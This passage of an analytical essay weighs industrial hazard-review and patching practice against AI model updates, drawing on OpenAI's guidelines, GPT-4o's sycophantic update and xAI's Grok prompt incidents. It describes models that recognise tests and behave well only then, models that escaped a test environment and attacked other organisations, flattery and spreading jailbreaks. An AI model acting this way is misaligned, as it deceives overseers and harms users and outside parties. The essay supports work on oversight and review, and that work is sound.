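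A plant engineer would recognise most of OpenAI's guidelines. Any one leader can stop a run, so a doubter does not need to persuade a majority, and the pause plan makes approval conditional on facts that may change. But everyone who can veto a run works for OpenAI. The guidelines also cover only training, so they would not require a safety case for loosening a classifier or editing a system prompt. Whether they cover the routine retraining of a public model depends on what OpenAI counts as a frontier run. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

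### Where a model resists review

A HAZOP team has drawings that show every pipe, and its engineers know what each pipe is for. An AI developer has an exact record of the model's weights but no comparable account of what they do. An analyst can divide the deployed system into parts, but most of what could go wrong with a retrained model lies inside the model itself.

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes this objection further. MIRI, which regards advanced AI as an extreme danger, argues that any list of worrying scenarios will be incomplete, potentially fatally so, because a system unlike humans may do things that people could not have expected. It wants developers to estimate the total risk of their approach and stop if the risk exceeds the benefit. The objection to lists is sound, but being unable to foresee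 what a system will do also makes the total risk hard to estimate. MIRI's argument is therefore a better reason to stop or slow down than to choose another method of review.

The second difficulty is that people use a general-purpose model for almost anything. HAZOP gives questionable results when the boundary of the study is too wide or vague, according to the work on human–robot interactions. Rismani and colleagues had this problem with image generators. A boundary around "use of the demo" was too loose to show which hazards anyone could control, so they redrew it around making and publishing one storyboard, where the artist's prompt, the safety filter and the decision to publish are all points of control. A deployer can narrow the boundary in the same way for its own product, but the developer would need such a study for every important use, and users will keep finding new uses.

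Changes also interact. If a developer combines ten changes in one update, there are 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. No team can discuss them all. It can test the finished combination, as OpenAI does, but only for effects it has thought to measure. If the test reveals a fault, the team may still not know which changes caused it. Smaller updates would make the cause easier to find but require more reviews.

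Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. A valve has no such ability, so a plant can trust that a valve which closed in the test would have closed in the same conditions during normal operation. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to a share f of certain requests in real use, but recognises a share q of the test requests and behaves well on all of those. The tests will then show a failure rate of

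m = f × (1 − q)

If f is 2 per cent and q is 50 per cent, the tests show 1 per cent. If an update leaves f unchanged but raises q to 90 per cent, the tests show 0.2 per cent. This looks like a fivefold improvement, so a reviewer who compares only the scores would approve the update.

OpenAI's training guidelines require staff to track whether models recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, according to 卜. This tracking is necessary, but the developer cannot infer f from knowing that q is high. It also needs evidence from real use, which arrives after the update has reached somebody. For this hazard, a review before release can support a decision to begin a small, closely monitored rollout, but it cannot replace that rollout.

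### What a review can do without a complete list

A developer can limit the review to a few severe harms that it names in advance. Mylius recommends this where a company already knows which hazards it fears most. STPA suits this approach because it links each unsafe command to particular losses, so the team can analyse in depth only the commands that could contribute to, say, a biological attack. This makes the review small enough to finish, though the team still has no engineering drawing of the model's weights.

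Hazards outside the list therefore get less attention. The 15 April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracked three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Nine days later, OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, whose fault fell outside all three areas. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). A developer that limits its in-depth reviews to catastrophes still needs a less detailed review for ordinary harms, and the table of deviations above would be a reasonable start.

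A review can also record the assumptions behind a decision for later checking. For the ratings update, the team might write that expert reviewers agree with at least 90 per cent of users' thumbs-down ratings, that the model corrects false claims as often as before, and that few people use it for more than two hours a day. Each assumption gets a measurement, a limit and a named person who reopens the review if the measurement crosses the limit. If use rises to five hours a day, the team has a reason to investigate even if it did not predict the harm or imagine why people would stay that long.

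Real use improves the next review. Limited use by OpenAI's staff of its long-running model exposed failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI restored limited access only after it began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more control. A plant similarly revisits its hazard analysis when it learns something new. The method still fails against a harm that comes without warning and cannot be undone, which is the case that worries MIRI most.

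### A formal place to object

Even a review that finds nothing new can change a decision if it requires someone to respond to a doubt. The expert testers who found GPT-4o slightly off had no process for getting a response. They would have put their unease in writing in a dissent report, and the team would have had to reply before the launch.

Recent events at OpenAI show why hazard review matters and why a form may not be enough. Two employees warned top executives about weak security months before the company's models escaped their test environment and attacked other organisations, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives told them that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees had found the hazard and reported it to people with the power to act, but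 no rule required the work to wait for an answer.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, doubts that rules are the main problem. He resigned and wrote in The Atlantic in October 2026 that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blames a culture in which launches follow one another too quickly for proper care, and he wants the rigour of a nuclear plant. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

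A dissent report also needs an author who isn't afraid to write it. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the decision was unrelated to raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as they used to. Whoever is right about the dismissals, that fear would weaken any review that relies on staff to object. A developer could reduce the problem by letting an outside reviewer write some of the dissent reports and by publishing how often an objection delayed or changed an update. Two years without such a case would suggest that the reports were a formality.

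### The dispute over imported standards

HAZOP and STPA are among the practices that people want to bring to AI from older industries. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) examine the wider effort in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a February report from the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative. They note that most AI risk-management standards address systems with narrow purposes, and that frontier developers' new safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management or may even undermine it.

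In response, developers could change their practices to fit the standards, which contain lessons that other industries learned from accidents. Standards bodies could instead change the standards, because a company that must state the intended use of a general-purpose product may write something vague. Ziosi and colleagues do not choose between these options, but they sort the open problems into three kinds: a lack of scientific agreement, a conflict with established frameworks, and a failure to carry out what everyone already accepts.

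The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Models' ability to recognise tests is mainly a scientific problem, which a stricter procedure will not solve. Unbounded use conflicts with the frameworks, and standards bodies and developers could resolve that conflict by requiring separate reviews for the most important uses. Ignoring a written warning to meet a release date is a failure of practice that developers can correct now.

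The choice of standard can also affect whether an update passes review. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as harms. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety guide, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. A developer using the general definition could count higher user ratings as a benefit that offsets some flattery by the model. Under the safety definition, it would first have to establish how much harm the flattery does. Ziosi and colleagues give Guide 51 priority for frontier AI.

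## The cost of waiting

While reviewers check an update for hazards, the old version keeps running with any flaws it has. The fourth premise, that review does more good than slower updates do harm, therefore depends on what the update fixes. Plants face this conflict whenever a vendor issues a security patch, which fixes a flaw an attacker could use.

### Why plants delay security patches

NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) warns that a patch may remove a vulnerability but create a greater risk to production or safety. For instance, a control program may lose some of its functions when the operating system beneath it changes. Patching can also turn on features that staff had deliberately disabled, so they should check the configuration afterwards.

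Plants test a patch and wait for a planned outage to install it, as they do with other updates. NIST advises them to test the patch on an offline system, repeat older tests to check that it hasn't broken anything else, and let people who know the process decide when and how to install it. In a survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, 34 per cent of operational technology teams applied vendor-approved patches on a schedule that engineers had defined and tested beforehand.

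During the wait, the plant relies on compensating controls, which limit the danger without repairing the flaw. Suppose a waterworks learns that the file-sharing program on one of its servers has a security flaw, and the next planned outage is ten weeks away. Staff can turn off file sharing, block its port at the firewall and watch the server's logs. An attacker would then have trouble reaching the flaw.

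### The power grid's deadline

The grid's rules make this advice mandatory. Under NERC's *CIP-007-6*, a utility must check for new patches at least every 35 days and decide which ones apply to its more important systems. It then has another 35 days to install each of those patches, or to write or revise a dated mitigation plan that states how it will reduce the risk and by when. A patch released just after one check could therefore wait about ten weeks before the utility has to install it or have a plan.

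The standard sets no maximum length for the plan. NERC accepts in its guidance that patching a running system sometimes poses a greater risk to the grid than the vulnerability does, and that utilities may forbid changes during high demand or threatening weather. A plan's deadline can even be an event, such as "at next scheduled outage of at least two days duration". But a designated senior manager or their delegate must approve any extension or change to the plan.

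Energy Central criticises the rule for ignoring how much risk each vulnerability poses. A utility must spend time on a patch that removes almost no risk, even if other work would protect the grid better. ReliabilityFirst's *Patch Management Mitigation Plans* (2018) notes that the rule also leaves out vulnerabilities for which nobody has released a patch, and advises utilities to look for those as well.

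The mitigation plan is worth copying for AI developers, though they have no reason to copy the 35 days. The plan prevents delay through inaction, because somebody has to decide to wait, reduce the danger in the meantime and set a date.

### Emergency and temporary changes

Sometimes a plant cannot wait for a full review. OSHA's rule has no exemption for emergencies, so a plant's emergency procedure has to shorten the review without skipping it. Suppose a cooling pump fails at two in the morning and control-room staff want to connect a hired one. The shift manager phones the engineer on call, and they work through OSHA's five questions. The manager then authorises the hired pump for 72 hours, and a full review begins in the morning. If nobody has approved the pump when the 72 hours end, staff disconnect it.

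The end date matters because the hired pump stays in place after the urgency passes. NIST recommends a similar limit when a vendor needs temporary remote access for a repair. A timer can cut off the access automatically, or the plant's change procedure can require someone to confirm that it has ended.

### How an unchanged model becomes less safe

Safeguards lose their value as attackers learn. NERC's guidance notes that antivirus programs that recognise attacks by known patterns, called signatures, work against new threats only if someone keeps the signatures up to date. Language models have a similar weakness. Once someone posts a jailbreak online, a form of words that gets the model to answer a request it should refuse, thousands of people can use it the same day. The safeguard is then weaker even though the developer has changed nothing. This is also why a deployer's right to refuse updates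 should not cover safeguards that protect outsiders.

NERC wants some machines to get new malware signatures faster than others. A workstation where staff plug in portable drives may benefit from the latest signatures with minimal testing. The utility should test thoroughly first if a false alarm could disable equipment that the grid needs. An AI developer could make the same distinction. If a new classifier wrongly blocks a question about drug doses, it might cause a student writing an essay to lose a few minutes, but it could also delay a nurse treating an overdose.

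### When a review is worth the delay

A simple rule compares the two dangers. A review that takes d days is worth the delay if

B > d × h

where B is the expected harm that the review removes from the update and h is the harm that the existing fault causes each day. B is itself the product of three things: the chance that the update contains a serious fault, the share of such faults that the review would catch, and the harm a faulty update would do before the developer withdrew it.

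The table shows invented counts of cases of serious harm. The safeguard fix closes a jailbreak that people are using to write malicious software. The personality update makes a chatbot less curt, because its manner puts off a few people who badly need help.

| | Safeguard fix | Personality update |
|---|---|---|
| Daily harm from the existing fault (h) | 4 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the update has a serious fault | 5% | 5% |
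| Harm if a faulty update goes out | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share of faults that the review catches | 60% | 50% |
| Expected harm that the review removes (B) | 6 | 25 |
| Longest delay worth accepting (B ÷ h) | 1.5 days | 50 days |

A faulty personality does more harm here because people may take longer to recognise the problem, as with GPT-4o's flattery. Delaying the personality update for a two-week review allows 7 cases and prevents 25, whereas the same delay to the safeguard fix would allow 56 and prevent 6.

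The last row gives the break-even review time, which is longer than the best review time. Suppose four hours of automated tests would catch 40 per cent of the faults in the safeguard fix, and experts would need the remaining 32 hours of the day and a half to bring the total to 60 per cent. The tests would prevent 4 cases while the delay allowed about 0.7, but the expert review would prevent only 2 more while its delay allowed 5.3. The developer should run the automated tests, release the fix and let the experts continue afterwards.

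A compensating control, such as a temporary filter, allows a longer delay. If the filter blocks 90 per cent of the attacks, h falls from 4 to 0.4 and the longest acceptable delay rises to 15 days. The filter is an update too, and it will probably block some harmless requests, so it needs a quick test of its own and an end date. Delay also does more harm than the rule implies if the jailbreak is spreading. A week's wait allows 28 cases at a steady 4 a day, but 508 if the daily number starts at 4 and doubles every day.

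The rule is least reliable for updates that might contribute to a catastrophe, because no developer can say whether the chance of that is one in a thousand or one in a million, and B changes a thousandfold between the two. The person making the estimate may also want the update to go out, and could easily find numbers that favour release. Even so, rough numbers show that a single waiting period for all updates would be a mistake. The fourth premise holds comfortably for most personality changes, but for an urgent safeguard fix it holds only if the review is short.

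### Two changes to Grok

Editing the system prompt is one of the quickest ways to change a model's behaviour, and OpenAI used it to curb GPT-4o's flattery overnight. Two incidents with Grok, xAI's chatbot that answers posts on the social network X, show how much damage such edits can do.

On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed Grok's prompt so that it gave a particular response on a political topic. Grok began telling people about "white genocide" in South Africa whatever they had asked about, including a baseball player's salary. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said the change was unauthorised and admitted that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes.

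The statement gives no end time for the change. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours, and that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before explaining the replies. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, to add checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, and to have a team watching for bad answers around the clock.

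Less than eight weeks later, Grok praised Hitler. According to xAI's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company updated code upstream of Grok at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, and the update unexpectedly brought back old instructions. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Others told it to reply like a human and reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and Grok echoed hate speech when a thread contained it.

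Staff noticed the replies the next morning and tested the instructions to find which lines had caused them. The update had been live for 16 hours when xAI disabled the bot. The company then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

xAI's explanation may be incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points out that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, and that the new version told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The statement that Engadget quotes blames the old code.

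In May, somebody evaded xAI's review. xAI did not mention a review in its statement about July, so it is unclear whether one took place. The check it promised in May may not have helped anyway, because it covered employees who edit the prompt. A change to other code could alter the instructions Grok receives without triggering that check. Plants try to avoid this gap by reviewing any change that affects the process, whichever document or machine is altered.

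Staff could see the fault in ordinary replies within hours, so an hour spent running the new version on a few hundred old threads, including some ugly ones, would probably have revealed it. Nothing in xAI's account suggests that the July update was too urgent to wait an hour.

Turning Grok off removed a danger without introducing new behaviour, so it needed much less review than the update had. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule for research models that relies on this difference. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert from the monitors is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A refinery could not safely adopt such a rule for its whole process, because shutting down is hazardous, but most chatbots can stop at any moment.

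### The pace of releases

Developers now release models so often that a review lasting several weeks would overlap with the next release. Between 5 May and 9 July 2026, OpenAI introduced two models and changed the style of one of them. Anthropic added a model to its list roughly every three weeks that year.

AI developers sometimes slow down. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would hold back development of its Astra model until it had suitable safeguards. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added roughly 20 per cent to the computation being monitored.

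A day later, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Axios wrote that both companies were slowing some releases or offering models to selected partners first, but neither was stopping.

Competition can inflate h, the daily harm from the fault in the delay rule. A company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't, and its managers will feel that loss every day, although it harms nobody outside the company. If they add it to h, almost any review will look too slow. When employees warned OpenAI's executives about weak security, the executives gave a similar reason, the need to release models on time.

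This pressure is strongest for new models with new abilities. It is a poor reason to skip the review of an ordinary update, because hardly any customer would leave over a one-day delay to a change in tone. OpenAI could have delayed the GPT-4o update by a week, and xAI its July update by a day, at very little commercial cost.

### Learning by deploying often

Some people think slower updates would make AI less safe. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* presents safety as a science that advances through iterative deployment, in which the developer learns from repeated releases. The company does not believe it can predict every problem from theory, so it wants to test systems in the real world as well as the laboratory. Its limited trial of a long-running model among staff supports this view, because the trial exposed failures that earlier tests had missed.

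Frequent releases can also be smaller, which makes faults easier to trace and undo. A developer that releases one change a month can withdraw the latest and keep the others, whereas rolling back a release of twelve changes removes all twelve. Staff also get regular practice at releasing and rolling back, unlike staff at a plant that changes its software once every two years.

This is a good argument against saving up changes for one large update, but a less convincing one against review, because the developer learns only from faults that somebody detects, and users bear the harm in the meantime. If a developer updates a model every three weeks, a harm that takes three months to develop will appear after the model has been replaced about four times, and the developer may not know which version caused it. Frequent releases also make more work for deployers, who have to run their tests again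 for each one.

The number of people exposed also has little effect on what a developer learns from real use, since even OpenAI's limited staff trial was informative. Deploying frequently to small groups would preserve most of the benefit, but would miss harms so rare that only a very large group would reveal them.

### Gates that bind every developer

If waiting puts a developer at a disadvantage mainly because its rivals do not wait, a rule that binds all of them would remove much of that disadvantage. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI proposed such a rule in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026). They want to limit how far AI systems can exceed human abilities and to adjust the limits as confidence in safety grows.

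*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a news analysis published the next day, explains how the gates would work. Developers would agree on a series of thresholds and would have to show at each one that they had adequate safeguards before continuing. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor the model. It suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to tell when a model has reached a threshold. It argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, and says its own pause in training and evaluation hurt it competitively.

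The proposal leaves the hardest questions open, including where to set the first threshold and what evidence would pass the monitoring check. According to the analysis, an agreement would also have to name who reviews the evidence and who can require a pause. Perplexity could show that a model is due for scrutiny, but not whether people can monitor it.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, goes further and asks for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposes required risk assessments, testing and auditing; outside evaluators embedded in each company; a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over the building of its successors; and control over the overall pace of the frontier. He rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable. He also thinks competition can improve safety, because job candidates and customers reward responsible companies and rivals then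 copy them. On that view, companies could adopt some gates voluntarily, but he still considers a commercial race to the bottom "very real".

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), which is about AI regulation in general, argues for light-touch rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. It notes that any law would have to survive a veto by an administration that also wants light-touch rules. Letting the leading companies design the gates is also a worry, because they can afford a large safety department and a smaller rival may not be able to.

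The case for shared gates is strongest for training and releasing much more capable models, where a mistake could be irreversible and a company that waited alone would fall behind its competitors. It is much weaker for routine updates. A threshold based on capability would not have stopped the GPT-4o update or either change to Grok, since none of them needed a more capable model to do harm. A gate that covered every update would need an emergency route for safeguard fixes, or known holes would stay open while developers waited for permission. Legal approval for reactors and medical devices can be slower because their regulators rarely face a new attack that spreads within a day.
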